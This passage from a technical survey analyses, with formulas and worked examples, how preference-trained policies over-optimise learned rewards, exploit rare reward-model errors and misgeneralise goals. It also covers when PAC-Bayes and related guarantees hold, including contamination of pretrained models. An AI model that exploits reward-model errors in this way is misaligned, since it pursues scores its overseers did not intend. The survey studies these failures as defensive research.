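Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. We can calculate its distance from the reference policy exactly if no two responses have the same score. Rank the reference policy's responses by score on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$ on this scale, where the reference policy has density 1. Therefore

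$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

$$1+\chi^2=\int_0^1(nu^{n-1})^2\,du=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

The actual divergences can be smaller when there are ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that the KL formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is an upper bound when the number of possible responses is finite. Mroueh extended this result to more general rewards and other divergences.

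For $n=64$, the KL divergence is 3.17 nats and the amplification factor $A$ is 5.7. These are the values for other $n$:

| Responses sampled | KL, nats | $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ | Amplification factor $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.4 | 22.6 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 173 |

The limit based on KL multiplies $\sigma_e$ by the third column, and the limit based on chi-squared multiplies the root-mean-square error by the fourth. The chi-squared limit can be better because $\sigma_e$ can be much larger than the root-mean-square error.

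Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are worthless but the reward model scores them as perfect, and it gives all the others their correct, lower scores. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1. Best-of-64 sampling picks a worthless response whenever the sample contains one, which happens 47% of the time, so the average error rises from 0.01 to 0.47. Using 0.1 for $\sigma_e$ would limit the rise to 0.25, which is too low. The correct $\sigma_e$ is about 0.33, which gives a limit of 0.82. The chi-squared bound limits the average error to 0.57 without any assumption about tails.

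### When rare errors are very large

If the error has heavy tails, meaning that its probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$, no value of $\sigma_e$ is large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average learned reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for $t\ge1$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a hundred responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has an average error about 15 higher and a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average error by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the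 error were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise its average by at most about 0.02.

If the true reward has light tails, it barely changes at such a small divergence, even as the learned reward rises without limit. This is disappointing but not harmful. But if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, for example because a rare response does enormous damage, then by the same theorem with the sign reversed, a tiny divergence can cause an arbitrarily large average loss.

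The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow during training. They also point out that bounding the learned reward removes the problem but can create another if the true stakes are unbounded, as with financial losses.

The scores of the two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, overrates. If a policy produced the highest-scoring of these sequences in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. These results are encouraging, but they cover two fairly small models and describe the distribution of scores rather than of errors. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible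 sequences.

Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty eventually makes the true reward as large as one likes if it has no upper limit, both it and the error have light tails, and the two are independent. Independence is essential. Suppose true quality follows a standard Gaussian, and the reward model is exact for unusually good or bad responses but has a random error, with mean zero and variance 4, for those within one unit of average. Selecting for ever higher scores then selects responses from that middle range with large errors, so average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but within that range the best responses need the smallest errors to reach a high score.)

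### Penalising the density ratio instead

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence rises as KL falls. The amplification factor is about 316 for the policy at a KL of 0.15 nats and 10,000 for the one at 0.0003 nats. KL depends on the logarithm of the density ratio and chi-squared on the ratio itself, so multiplying the probability of a very rare response by a huge factor adds little to KL but can add a lot to chi-squared.

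Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore add a chi-squared penalty. It makes the learner pessimistic without an explicit confidence region. For any $\beta>0$, $A\varepsilon\le\beta A^2+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$ be the learned and true average rewards of a policy, both measured relative to the reference policy, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the root-mean-square error in reward differences. Then every policy satisfies

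$$\hat J(\pi)-\beta A_\pi^2\le J(\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The penalised score can exceed the true reward only by a constant that is the same for all policies, so the learner gains nothing by moving to responses where the reward model is unreliable. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the penalised score, its regret relative to any policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$A_{\pi^*}\varepsilon+\beta A_{\pi^*}^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

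which is $2A_{\pi^*}\varepsilon$ at the best $\beta$. The learned policy's own amplification factor has dropped out, so the data need to cover only the policy we want to match, as with the pessimistic learner of the previous section.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a small change to DPO. They replace DPO's $\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $z+\log z$. The new term $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. They keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and DPO can then no longer express the reward in terms of the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under the combined penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most about 11, up to a constant, compared with 22,000 under a KL penalty alone.

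They illustrate the difference with four responses. Here is their example for 1,000 comparisons, with the probabilities worked out. The reference policy writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/2,000, and a worthless filler takes the rest. In about 14% of data sets neither rare response appears, so the learner cannot tell which is the good one. If it guesses wrong, these are the results:

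| Penalty | $\beta$ | Safe response | Overrated response | Loss against the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
| KL | 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.003 |

A $\beta$ of 0.15 is close to the best for the KL penalty. A larger value leaves too much probability on the filler. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder example in which no $\beta$ works well.

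Their guarantee has practical limits. It contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest reward, and the best $\beta$ depends on how well the data cover the unknown target policy. It also assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that this is often false. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. When responses come from other models, distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to where the reward model is accurate.

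Barla and colleagues instead train several policies on separate parts of the data and give each response the lowest probability, after rescaling, that any of them assigns. Policies trained on different comparisons tend to disagree about responses that the data cover poorly, so those responses become unlikely. This method also needs the data to cover only the target policy, though the proof is for finite sets of prompts and responses. In experiments it consistently beat DPO on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

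### Measured over-optimisation

A policy is over-optimised when further training raises its learned reward but lowers its true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured the effect systematically. Since human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and optimised policies against the proxies. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward followed

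$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{for reinforcement learning},$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve rises in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ at first, as the theory allows, and peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. They fitted its form to data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then successfully predicted results up to 60,000.

In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings, but it suggests that a penalty protects the true reward only by keeping the policy from moving too far from the initial policy, not by steering it towards better responses along the way.

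DPO behaves similarly, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of DPO and related methods, as judged by GPT-4.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward. The difference persists with newer algorithms. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence for a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-$n$ came close to this limit, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. The same KL divergence can therefore represent different amounts of optimisation for different methods. Some changes to a policy, such as a new writing style, increase KL without affecting the reward.

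The early experiments did not establish how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. In their model each response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most

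$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root limit again. The other part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The learner has no information about the other responses, so at best it can pick the best suitable response among those compared. The expected maximum of $N$ Gaussian rewards is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above their mean.

This suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The budget grows logarithmically, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 2.3 nats.

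In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then measured the peak gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached for $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$. The fit remained good when they flipped about a third of the labels to imitate human inconsistency.

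The results support slow growth more clearly than they support the exact formula. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted significantly better for larger proxies. The assumption of independent rewards is extreme, since real reward models generalise to unseen responses. In the linear models of the previous section, comparisons of some responses give information about the value of others, and the reward error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Real reward models presumably lie between these two cases, so $\log(pM)$ is a starting point for choosing a KL budget, and people still need to check the finished policy's responses.

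## What must be true of how the data were sampled?

Most of the bounds so far rest on four conditions. The cases must be independent, they must come from the distribution the policy will face in use, extreme losses must be impossible or very rare, and the prior must not depend on the sample. Realisability is a separate condition on the policy class, not the data. If one of the four conditions fails, the formula still gives a number, but it may not be a valid bound. Counting fewer cases or collecting new ones repairs most violations, except for an unknown change of distribution, which no calculation on the training data can repair.

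### What counts as one case

The proofs use independence at one step. If the cases are independent, the average of an exponential of their sum equals a product of $n$ averages, so the probability of a large gap falls exponentially with $n$.

Suppose a robot runs for 100 episodes of 500 steps, with each episode in a new room. In 10% of rooms it gets stuck immediately and stays stuck, so the expected share of stuck steps is 10%. If we count steps, $n$ is 50,000 and the single-policy formula at $\delta=0.05$ adds 0.5 percentage points to the observed share. If we count episodes, $n$ is 100 and the formula adds 12.2 points. The observed share depends only on how many of the 100 rooms were bad, and 45% of the time there are nine or fewer. The upper limit calculated from steps is then below 10%, so it is wrong 45% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

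The right $n$ is the number of fresh draws from the distribution that the guarantee should cover. The draws are usually recorded trajectories for behaviour cloning, environments for robot certificates, and prompts for a fine-tuned language model. Sometimes the unit is larger, as in the SQL data of Zhu and colleagues, which contain 2.5 million questions about only 16,583 databases. Their penalty of 6 points is correct for new questions about the same databases. For questions about new databases, $n$ would be at most 16,583, and the same formula would give a penalty of about 48 points. Likewise, 100,000 comparisons from 50 labellers are only 50 draws if the aim is to predict what other people will prefer.

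### Counting steps with a mixing time

Using the number of episodes as the sample size wastes information if distant steps are nearly independent, and it is no help for a robot that runs continuously. An alternative is to use the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the current state barely depends on the starting state.

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, bound a policy's expected discounted return, in which a reward at step $h$ counts $\gamma^{h-1}$ times its value. For $T$ independent trajectories of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and $R$, the true average return is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, below the measured one by at most

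$$R\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2H}}{T(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\,\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is at least four times the mixing time. The fraction comes from a concentration inequality for Markov chains, which sums the squared effects that single steps can have on the return. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=500$, this sum is about 50, while the square of the largest possible return is about 9,870. The bound therefore gains a factor of nearly 200 from counting steps, but $\tau$ offsets some or all of that gain.

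For 100 trajectories, $R=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and a KL of zero, the margins are as follows. The largest possible return is 99.

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Mixing-time bound, $\tau=10$ | 3.6 |
| Mixing-time bound, $\tau=100$ | 11.5 |
| Mixing-time bound, $\tau=1{,}000$ | 36.5 |
| Ordinary PAC-Bayes, one case per trajectory | 16.2 |

The mixing-time bound is better only if $\tau$ is below about 200, which means the robot's state must depend very little on its state 50 steps earlier. Without an estimate of the mixing time, the only safe value here is $\tau=2{,}000$, since steps 500 apart always belong to different trajectories. The margin is then 51.6, three times the ordinary one.

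Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades, and check the estimate against other signals. Underestimating the mixing time can make the bound false, while overestimating it only loosens the bound. Rare events are a particular danger. If a robot gets permanently stuck in one rollout in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that it won't get stuck in any of 100 rollouts.

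They built the bound into soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on four simulated walking and running robots. Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm collected 100 new rollouts and recomputed the guarantee. The guaranteed return rose as the policies improved, and performance stayed competitive with ordinary soft actor-critic. On HalfCheetah, they also fixed the mixing time at values from 1 to 1,000 and report that the guarantee remained meaningful at every value. This shows that the bound can be non-vacuous, but it doesn't show which mixing time is correct.

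Their procedure uses one part of the new rollouts to choose the posterior and the rest to compute the bound. The rest therefore serves as a held-out test, which also makes the KL term unnecessary.

### Counting tokens with a martingale

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, use the number of tokens as the sample size $n$ without estimating a mixing time. They subtract from each token's loss its expected value given the preceding text. These differences have mean zero given any preceding text, so their running sum is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality gives nearly the same formula as Hoeffding's. With a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, this produced non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, compressed only by storing each weight in a few bits.

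In exchange, the conclusion is weaker. The theorem bounds the average loss on next tokens redrawn in contexts from the training data, but not the loss in new contexts. For behaviour cloning, it would bound the average loss on expert actions redrawn in the recorded states. If the expert is deterministic, each redrawn action is the same as the recorded one, so the theorem gives no information beyond the training loss.

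Lotfi and colleagues reply that the context usually falls far short of determining the next token, so a small bound still requires generalisation. They also estimated the quantity that the bound limits for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence, because larger models in one family tend to improve on every measure.

### Comparisons collected from the current policy

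Developers often gather preference data in rounds. They train a policy, collect comparisons of its responses, and retrain. As in DAgger, each round's data then depend on the earlier labels through the policy trained on them.

Ordinary averages can be biased when earlier results determine whether more data are collected. Suppose a response beats a reference answer half the time. The developer tests it once, drops it if it loses and tests it once more if it wins. Its recorded win rate is 0 if it loses the first test and averages 75% if it wins, so the overall average is 37.5% rather than 50%. The average is too low because a response that loses its first test never gets a second, which might have raised its score.

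Martingale inequalities still apply, because each new label is a fresh draw given everything that came before. But they bound the average error over all the rounds, and the error on the final policy's responses may be much higher. With ten equal rounds, an average error of 5% can mean 2% in each of the first nine and 32% in the last. The simplest fix is to freeze the policy and the reward model and then collect one more round. Given the past, those comparisons are independent, and 1,000 of them bound the reward model's error rate on that policy's responses to within 3.9 points.

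Another approach weights each old trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the policy that collected it. These weights can be enormous. If the new policy is 5% more likely to take each of 500 recorded actions, the weight is about 39 billion. Zitouni and colleagues therefore clip large weights. With non-negative rewards, clipping can only lower the estimated return, so it does not by itself invalidate a lower bound on the new policy's return.

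However, their proof has a gap for reweighted data. It assumes that changing one step affects only the rewards from that step on, but the weight multiplies the whole return. In the example above, the proof limits the last step's effect on a trajectory's return to 0.007, but an action that halves the weight could change a return of 50 by 25. The weights in their implementation can also exceed the true ratios. For example, two trajectories with ratios of 0.1 would each get a weight of 0.5. The theorem is therefore better supported when each policy is evaluated on its own rollouts.

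*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also weights trajectories unequally. It warns against simply replacing $n$ with an "effective sample size" in a PAC-Bayes bound, and uses a martingale inequality that accounts for the weights.

### When the world changes

The proofs treat the sample average as an estimate of the loss in use, which requires both to come from the same distribution. If they differ by a known amount, one can add a penalty. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. Recording only whether each attempt failed cannot increase a divergence, so the failure rates satisfy

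$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_{\text{new}}\,\|\,L_{\text{old}}\big)\le\kappa.$$

If the old failure rate is at most 7%, the new one is at most 19% for $\kappa=0.082$, 43% for $\kappa=0.5$ and 62% for $\kappa=1$, and the bound reaches 100% at $\kappa=2.7$ nats. The 19% figure agrees closely with the guarantee that Majumdar and colleagues computed for their changed obstacles. Such a bound is distributionally robust, meaning that it holds for every new distribution within the stated distance. A developer can also train against the worst distribution within that distance.

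Choosing $\kappa$ is difficult because the divergence of a real kitchen from a simulator is unknown. It is infinite if the kitchen contains anything the simulator never produces, and so is the chi-squared divergence, which measures coverage. A Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the old situations would have to move to become the new ones, can remain finite. But a bound based on it requires the policy's loss to change gradually with the situation, and this fails when a small shift in a handle's position makes a robot miss it.

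Fresh labelled cases from the new distribution keep a guarantee valid when the distribution changes. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantees fail under a change of domain without such data. In their cross-domain tests, 4,096 new prompts with 64 responses each give a margin of 2.4 points at $\delta=0.05$, however large the change. The mathematics student's guarantee on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, but the SQL student's guarantee in mathematics was 4 points below the base model's accuracy there.

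### Two goals that fit the same data

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy acts competently in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, because it coincided with the intended one in training. Suppose a robot learns to put mugs in the sink, and the sink is to the left of the stove in every training kitchen. A policy that heads for the sink and one that heads for the place left of the stove act identically in these kitchens, so they have the same training loss and the same score on any held-out test from them. In a kitchen with the sink to the right of the stove, the second policy drops the mug on the floor.

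No better formula can fix this, because two different worlds could produce the same training kitchens and demonstrations. In one, the owner wants mugs in the sink, and in the other, to the left of the stove. In the second world, a policy that puts mugs in the sink always fails in mirrored kitchens, so any upper limit on its failure rate there that is valid with 95% confidence must be 100% for at least 95% of training datasets. Since the limit is calculated from data that are the same in both worlds, it is just as uninformative in the first world, where the policy works perfectly.

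The data limit how often the two policies differ on the original distribution. If 1,000 randomly sampled kitchens all have the sink on the left, then at 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of kitchens from that source have it elsewhere. In another country, the sink could be elsewhere in half of kitchens. Including kitchens where the two goals call for different actions fixes this, but someone has to think of the difference first.

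### Losses without a limit

A bounded or light-tailed loss keeps the exponential average in the proofs finite. It also prevents rare cases missing from the sample from dominating the true average. If an accident costs a million dollars and happens once in 10,000 trials, the average cost is 100 dollars per trial. But a sample of 1,000 trials has a 90% chance of containing no accident, which makes the observed average zero. Hoeffding's inequality still holds with a range of a million dollars, but its margin is about 39,000 dollars.

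Lotfi and colleagues bound the log loss by smoothing the model's predictions, mixing in a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the $V$ possible tokens so that no token has a probability below $\alpha/V$. With 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.01$, the loss never exceeds 22.3 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model. The equivalent for a robot would be a policy that acts at random 1% of the time.

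Other bounds assume something about the tails of the loss distribution instead of a fixed range for the loss. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) uses a function that limits the exponential average and examines whether that function can be estimated accurately from the data. Accuracy is hard to establish in general because the sample may not contain the rare losses that matter most.

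### A prior that has seen the sample

If the prior were chosen after seeing the sample, the bound could certify a policy that has memorised its training data. When such a policy makes no errors on 1,000 training cases and the prior is set equal to the posterior, the KL divergence is zero and the formula gives a failure rate of at most 0.7% at $\delta=0.05$, even though the true rate could be 50%.

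The usual fix is to train the prior on one part of the sample and compute the bound on the other. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) points out that only the second part then counts towards $n$. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting bound, which is the standard formula with the size of the second part in place of $n$. The split is often worthwhile. With 1,000 cases, a training loss of 5% and a KL of 100, the inverted bound was 21.4%. If using half the cases for the prior reduces the KL to 5, the bound falls to 11.2%.

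*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes alternatives, such as a prior that may use the whole sample but must change little when a few cases change. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* lets training adjust the prior's parameters and adds a correction term to account for this.

### Has the pretrained model already read the questions?

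A pretrained model is a natural prior for fine-tuning, and it is valid if its training text didn't include the fine-tuning sample. The text may include similar problems, because a prior may depend on the distribution the sample was drawn from, but not on the sample itself.

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, searched for text prompts that turn CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text, into an image classifier. On the ImageNet data set, their bound on the error was 32%, close to the measured 26%. They warn that the bound may be invalid if CLIP was trained on the same images, which they could not check because CLIP's training data are not public.

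Zhu and colleagues rely on the same assumption for their guarantees but don't discuss it. Their mathematics problems come from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection from 2024, and their base model, Qwen3.5-4B, appeared in 2026.

Earlier Qwen models were probably trained on public benchmark problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, but none of the problems published later. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also finds signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-4B, which has a contamination score of 45.9% on the MATH benchmark, compared with about 15% for an older baseline model.

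Completion tests for contamination can give both false positives and false negatives. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that, given the first 80% of each problem, models exactly completed 6.2% of competition problems written after every tested model, presumably because the endings were predictable. The test can also miss contamination, since models fine-tuned from heavily flagged Qwen base models showed almost no recall.

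The mathematics guarantee would fail only if contamination were extensive. Suppose a model solves 60% of new problems and every problem it has memorised. With the penalty of 10.9 points, the guarantee holds until memorised problems exceed about 27% of the set. If half were memorised, the measured accuracy would be 80% and the guarantee 69%, which is nine points too high.

Keeping public problems out of fine-tuning doesn't make them new to the model if pretraining already included them. The test problems have to be newer than the model or newly generated. Rewording old problems may also remove much of the advantage of having seen them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that models pretrained on copies of the MATH test problems scored about the same as uncontaminated models when the problems had new wording or new numbers. Training Qwen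 with random rewards had raised its score on MATH-500, but Wu and colleagues found that it brought no reliable improvement on freshly generated arithmetic problems.

### Checks and repairs

Most of the checks depend on records of how people collected the data, because the data alone seldom reveal a violation.

| Assumption | Bounds that use it | How to check it | Known repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cases | Nearly all, including held-out tests and likelihood-based bounds | Look for shared rooms, objects, databases or labellers | Count the shared units, or use a mixing time or a martingale |
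| Data not collected in response to earlier results | The same | Read the collection log | Freeze the policy and collect a final round |
| Same distribution in use | All bounds on performance in use | Compare new inputs with old ones, which can reveal a change but not rule one out | Add a divergence penalty, or label fresh cases |
| Bounded or light-tailed loss | Hoeffding, most PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds | A fixed scoring range guarantees it, but a sample cannot confirm light tails | Clip the loss, smooth the predictions or count failures |
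| Prior independent of the sample | PAC-Bayes and compression bounds | Compare dates and training records, and test for memorised text | Split the sample, or use cases newer than the model |

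## Is there an error that more preference data cannot remove?

More labels reduce the error from a limited sample, but not the error from misunderstanding what the labels mean. Suppose 45% of raters would prefer the longer of two answers if they checked both carefully, but 55% choose it because they don't check. The estimated share has a standard error of 1.6 points with 1,000 labels and 0.16 points with 100,000. Both estimates centre on 55%, so extra labels only narrow the estimate around that figure, and the reward model still scores the longer answer higher.

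More preference data cannot remove an error if two worlds that require different policies produce the same labels, as in the mugs and sinks example in the previous section. This happens when raters want different things, misjudge what the agent can do, or give labels that are biased in particular contexts. The more general argument that each label carries too little information does not establish that an error is permanent.

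### Twenty questions

That argument rests on Fano's inequality, the limit on guessing from the first section, which has a short proof. Suppose a learner's guess at one of $M$ equally likely targets is wrong with probability $p$. To tell someone who knows the guess what the truth is, we first say whether the guess is right, which takes at most $\log 2$ nats on average. If it is wrong, we also say which other target is true, which takes at most $\log M$. The uncertainty that remains after the guess is therefore at most $\log2+p\log M$. It also equals the initial uncertainty, $\log M$, minus the mutual information $I$ between the truth and the guess, so

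$$p\ge1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log M}.$$

With $2^{20}$ (about a million) targets and one yes-or-no answer, $I$ is at most one bit and the learner errs at least 90% of the time. This lower bound falls to 45% after ten answers and to zero after 19. The answers to twenty well-chosen questions identify the target exactly.

### Feedback as a narrow channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the inequality to human feedback. A person's values $U$ shape a judgement $H$, which produces a label $Y$. Each step can lose information, so a label carries at most $C$ nats about the values, where $C$ is the capacity of the narrower step. If acting on the right target costs nothing and acting on a wrong one costs at least $\Delta$, the expected loss is at least

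$$\Delta\left(1-\frac{C+\log2}{\log M}\right).$$

With a million targets, one bit and $\Delta=1$, this floor is 0.9. The floor can be much lower for other losses. If the target is the correct order of ten responses and the loss is the fraction of pairs ordered incorrectly, $\Delta$ is 1/45 and the floor is about 2%.

The formula doesn't contain the number of labels, $m$, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the risk. But the learner in this theorem chooses its action from a single label. When Cao considers $m$ labels, Cao draws a new target for each one, so the paper never analyses several labels about the same target.

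The floor is correct for a chatbot that meets a new user, of one of a million equally common types, and gets one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Other people's labels cannot reveal this user's type. But developers usually fit a reward model to many labels that they assume share one target. If the labels are independent given the target, $k$ of them can carry up to $kC$ nats, and the floor becomes

$$\Delta\left(1-\frac{kC+\log2}{\log M}\right),$$

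which reaches zero at 19 one-bit labels. If raters flip 10% of labels at random, each carries at most 0.53 bits and the floor reaches zero at 36.

An error floor of zero doesn't guarantee success, since asking the same question 20 times would reveal little. A positive floor would remain however many labels were collected if they all came from the same limited judgement. For example, if raters can only sort the million targets into 1,000 groups, all the labels together carry at most $\log1000\approx6.9$ nats, and the learner errs at least 45% of the time. Cao instead assumes that the judgements behind different labels are independent.

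The paper's upper bound doesn't support the claim either. It is a square-root PAC-Bayes bound in which the expected KL is at most $mC$ plus other terms, so the limit on the generalisation gap never falls below $\sqrt{C/2}$, or 59 percentage points for one-bit labels. The limit stays this high because the bound also covers a learner that memorises one bit from every label. Raising the capacity $C$ lowers the floor but loosens the upper bound, which is vacuous once $C$ reaches 2 nats.

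### Raters who want different things

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that a permanent error can arise even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that each rater has personal utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers a response whose utility is higher by $z$ with probability $\sigma(bz)$, where $b$ measures how decisively raters choose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility, given unlimited comparisons.

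Their lower bound comes from a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones. Here is an example with $b=4.6$, which means that people choose a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 99% of cases:

| Users | Share | Utility of A | Utility of any other response | Choose A over another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 18.7% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Majority | 81.3% | 0 | 0.1 | 38.7% |
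| All | 100% | 0.187 | 0.081 | 50% |

Users are indifferent between any two responses other than A, so every comparison is a fair coin flip. With 100 responses, nobody can find A from such data, and a random choice earns 0.082 on average, while the best response earns 2.3 times as much. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from one half, because $\sigma$ flattens out.

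Gölz and colleagues show that if each user provides one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is 2.34 at $b=4.6$. Nash learning from human feedback, which solves the kind of game between policies that Wu and colleagues study, attains this limit.

Ordinary RLHF can do worse, because a single reward cannot represent all the win rates. Suppose 96% of users value responses A, B and C at 0.22, 0 and 1, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Against C, B wins 4.9% of comparisons and A wins 4.6%. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model ranks B above A. If the reference policy also hardly ever writes C, the KL limit effectively restricts the policy to A and B, and RLHF trains it to choose B. B's average utility is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for A, even though 70% of users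 would choose A over B in a direct comparison.

More data of the same kind would not correct this mistake, but a different method or more comparisons of A with B would. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $b$. The construction relies on comparing responses that differ greatly from the reference policy's outputs, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from that policy.

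### Asking each rater for more

Enough comparisons from one user would reveal that user's utilities, up to a constant, and even two can help. In the coin-flip example, suppose each user compares A with two other responses and answers independently each time. A wins both comparisons for 30.5% of users, while any other response wins both of its comparisons for 25%. A method can use this difference to identify A only if it tracks which labels came from the same person. RLHF and Nash learning don't, so the lower bound still applies to them.

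Having each user repeat a comparison a fixed number of times is not always enough to learn which option users prefer on average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers users who each compare the same two language models $d$ times. Such data determine only the first $d$ moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) of the users' choice probabilities. The paper constructs two populations that share these moments but have opposite average preferences. Detecting a smaller average difference requires more repetitions from each user.

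Asking users something other than which response they prefer could avoid the problem, even with one answer per person. Gölz and colleagues note that average answers would reveal the best response if the probability of a given answer were linear in utility. For example, one could ask users whether a response is worth more than a threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A user with utility 0.3 would say yes 30% of the time, so the share of yes answers estimates the average utility. This requires people to use the scale in the same way, a requirement that comparisons were meant to avoid.

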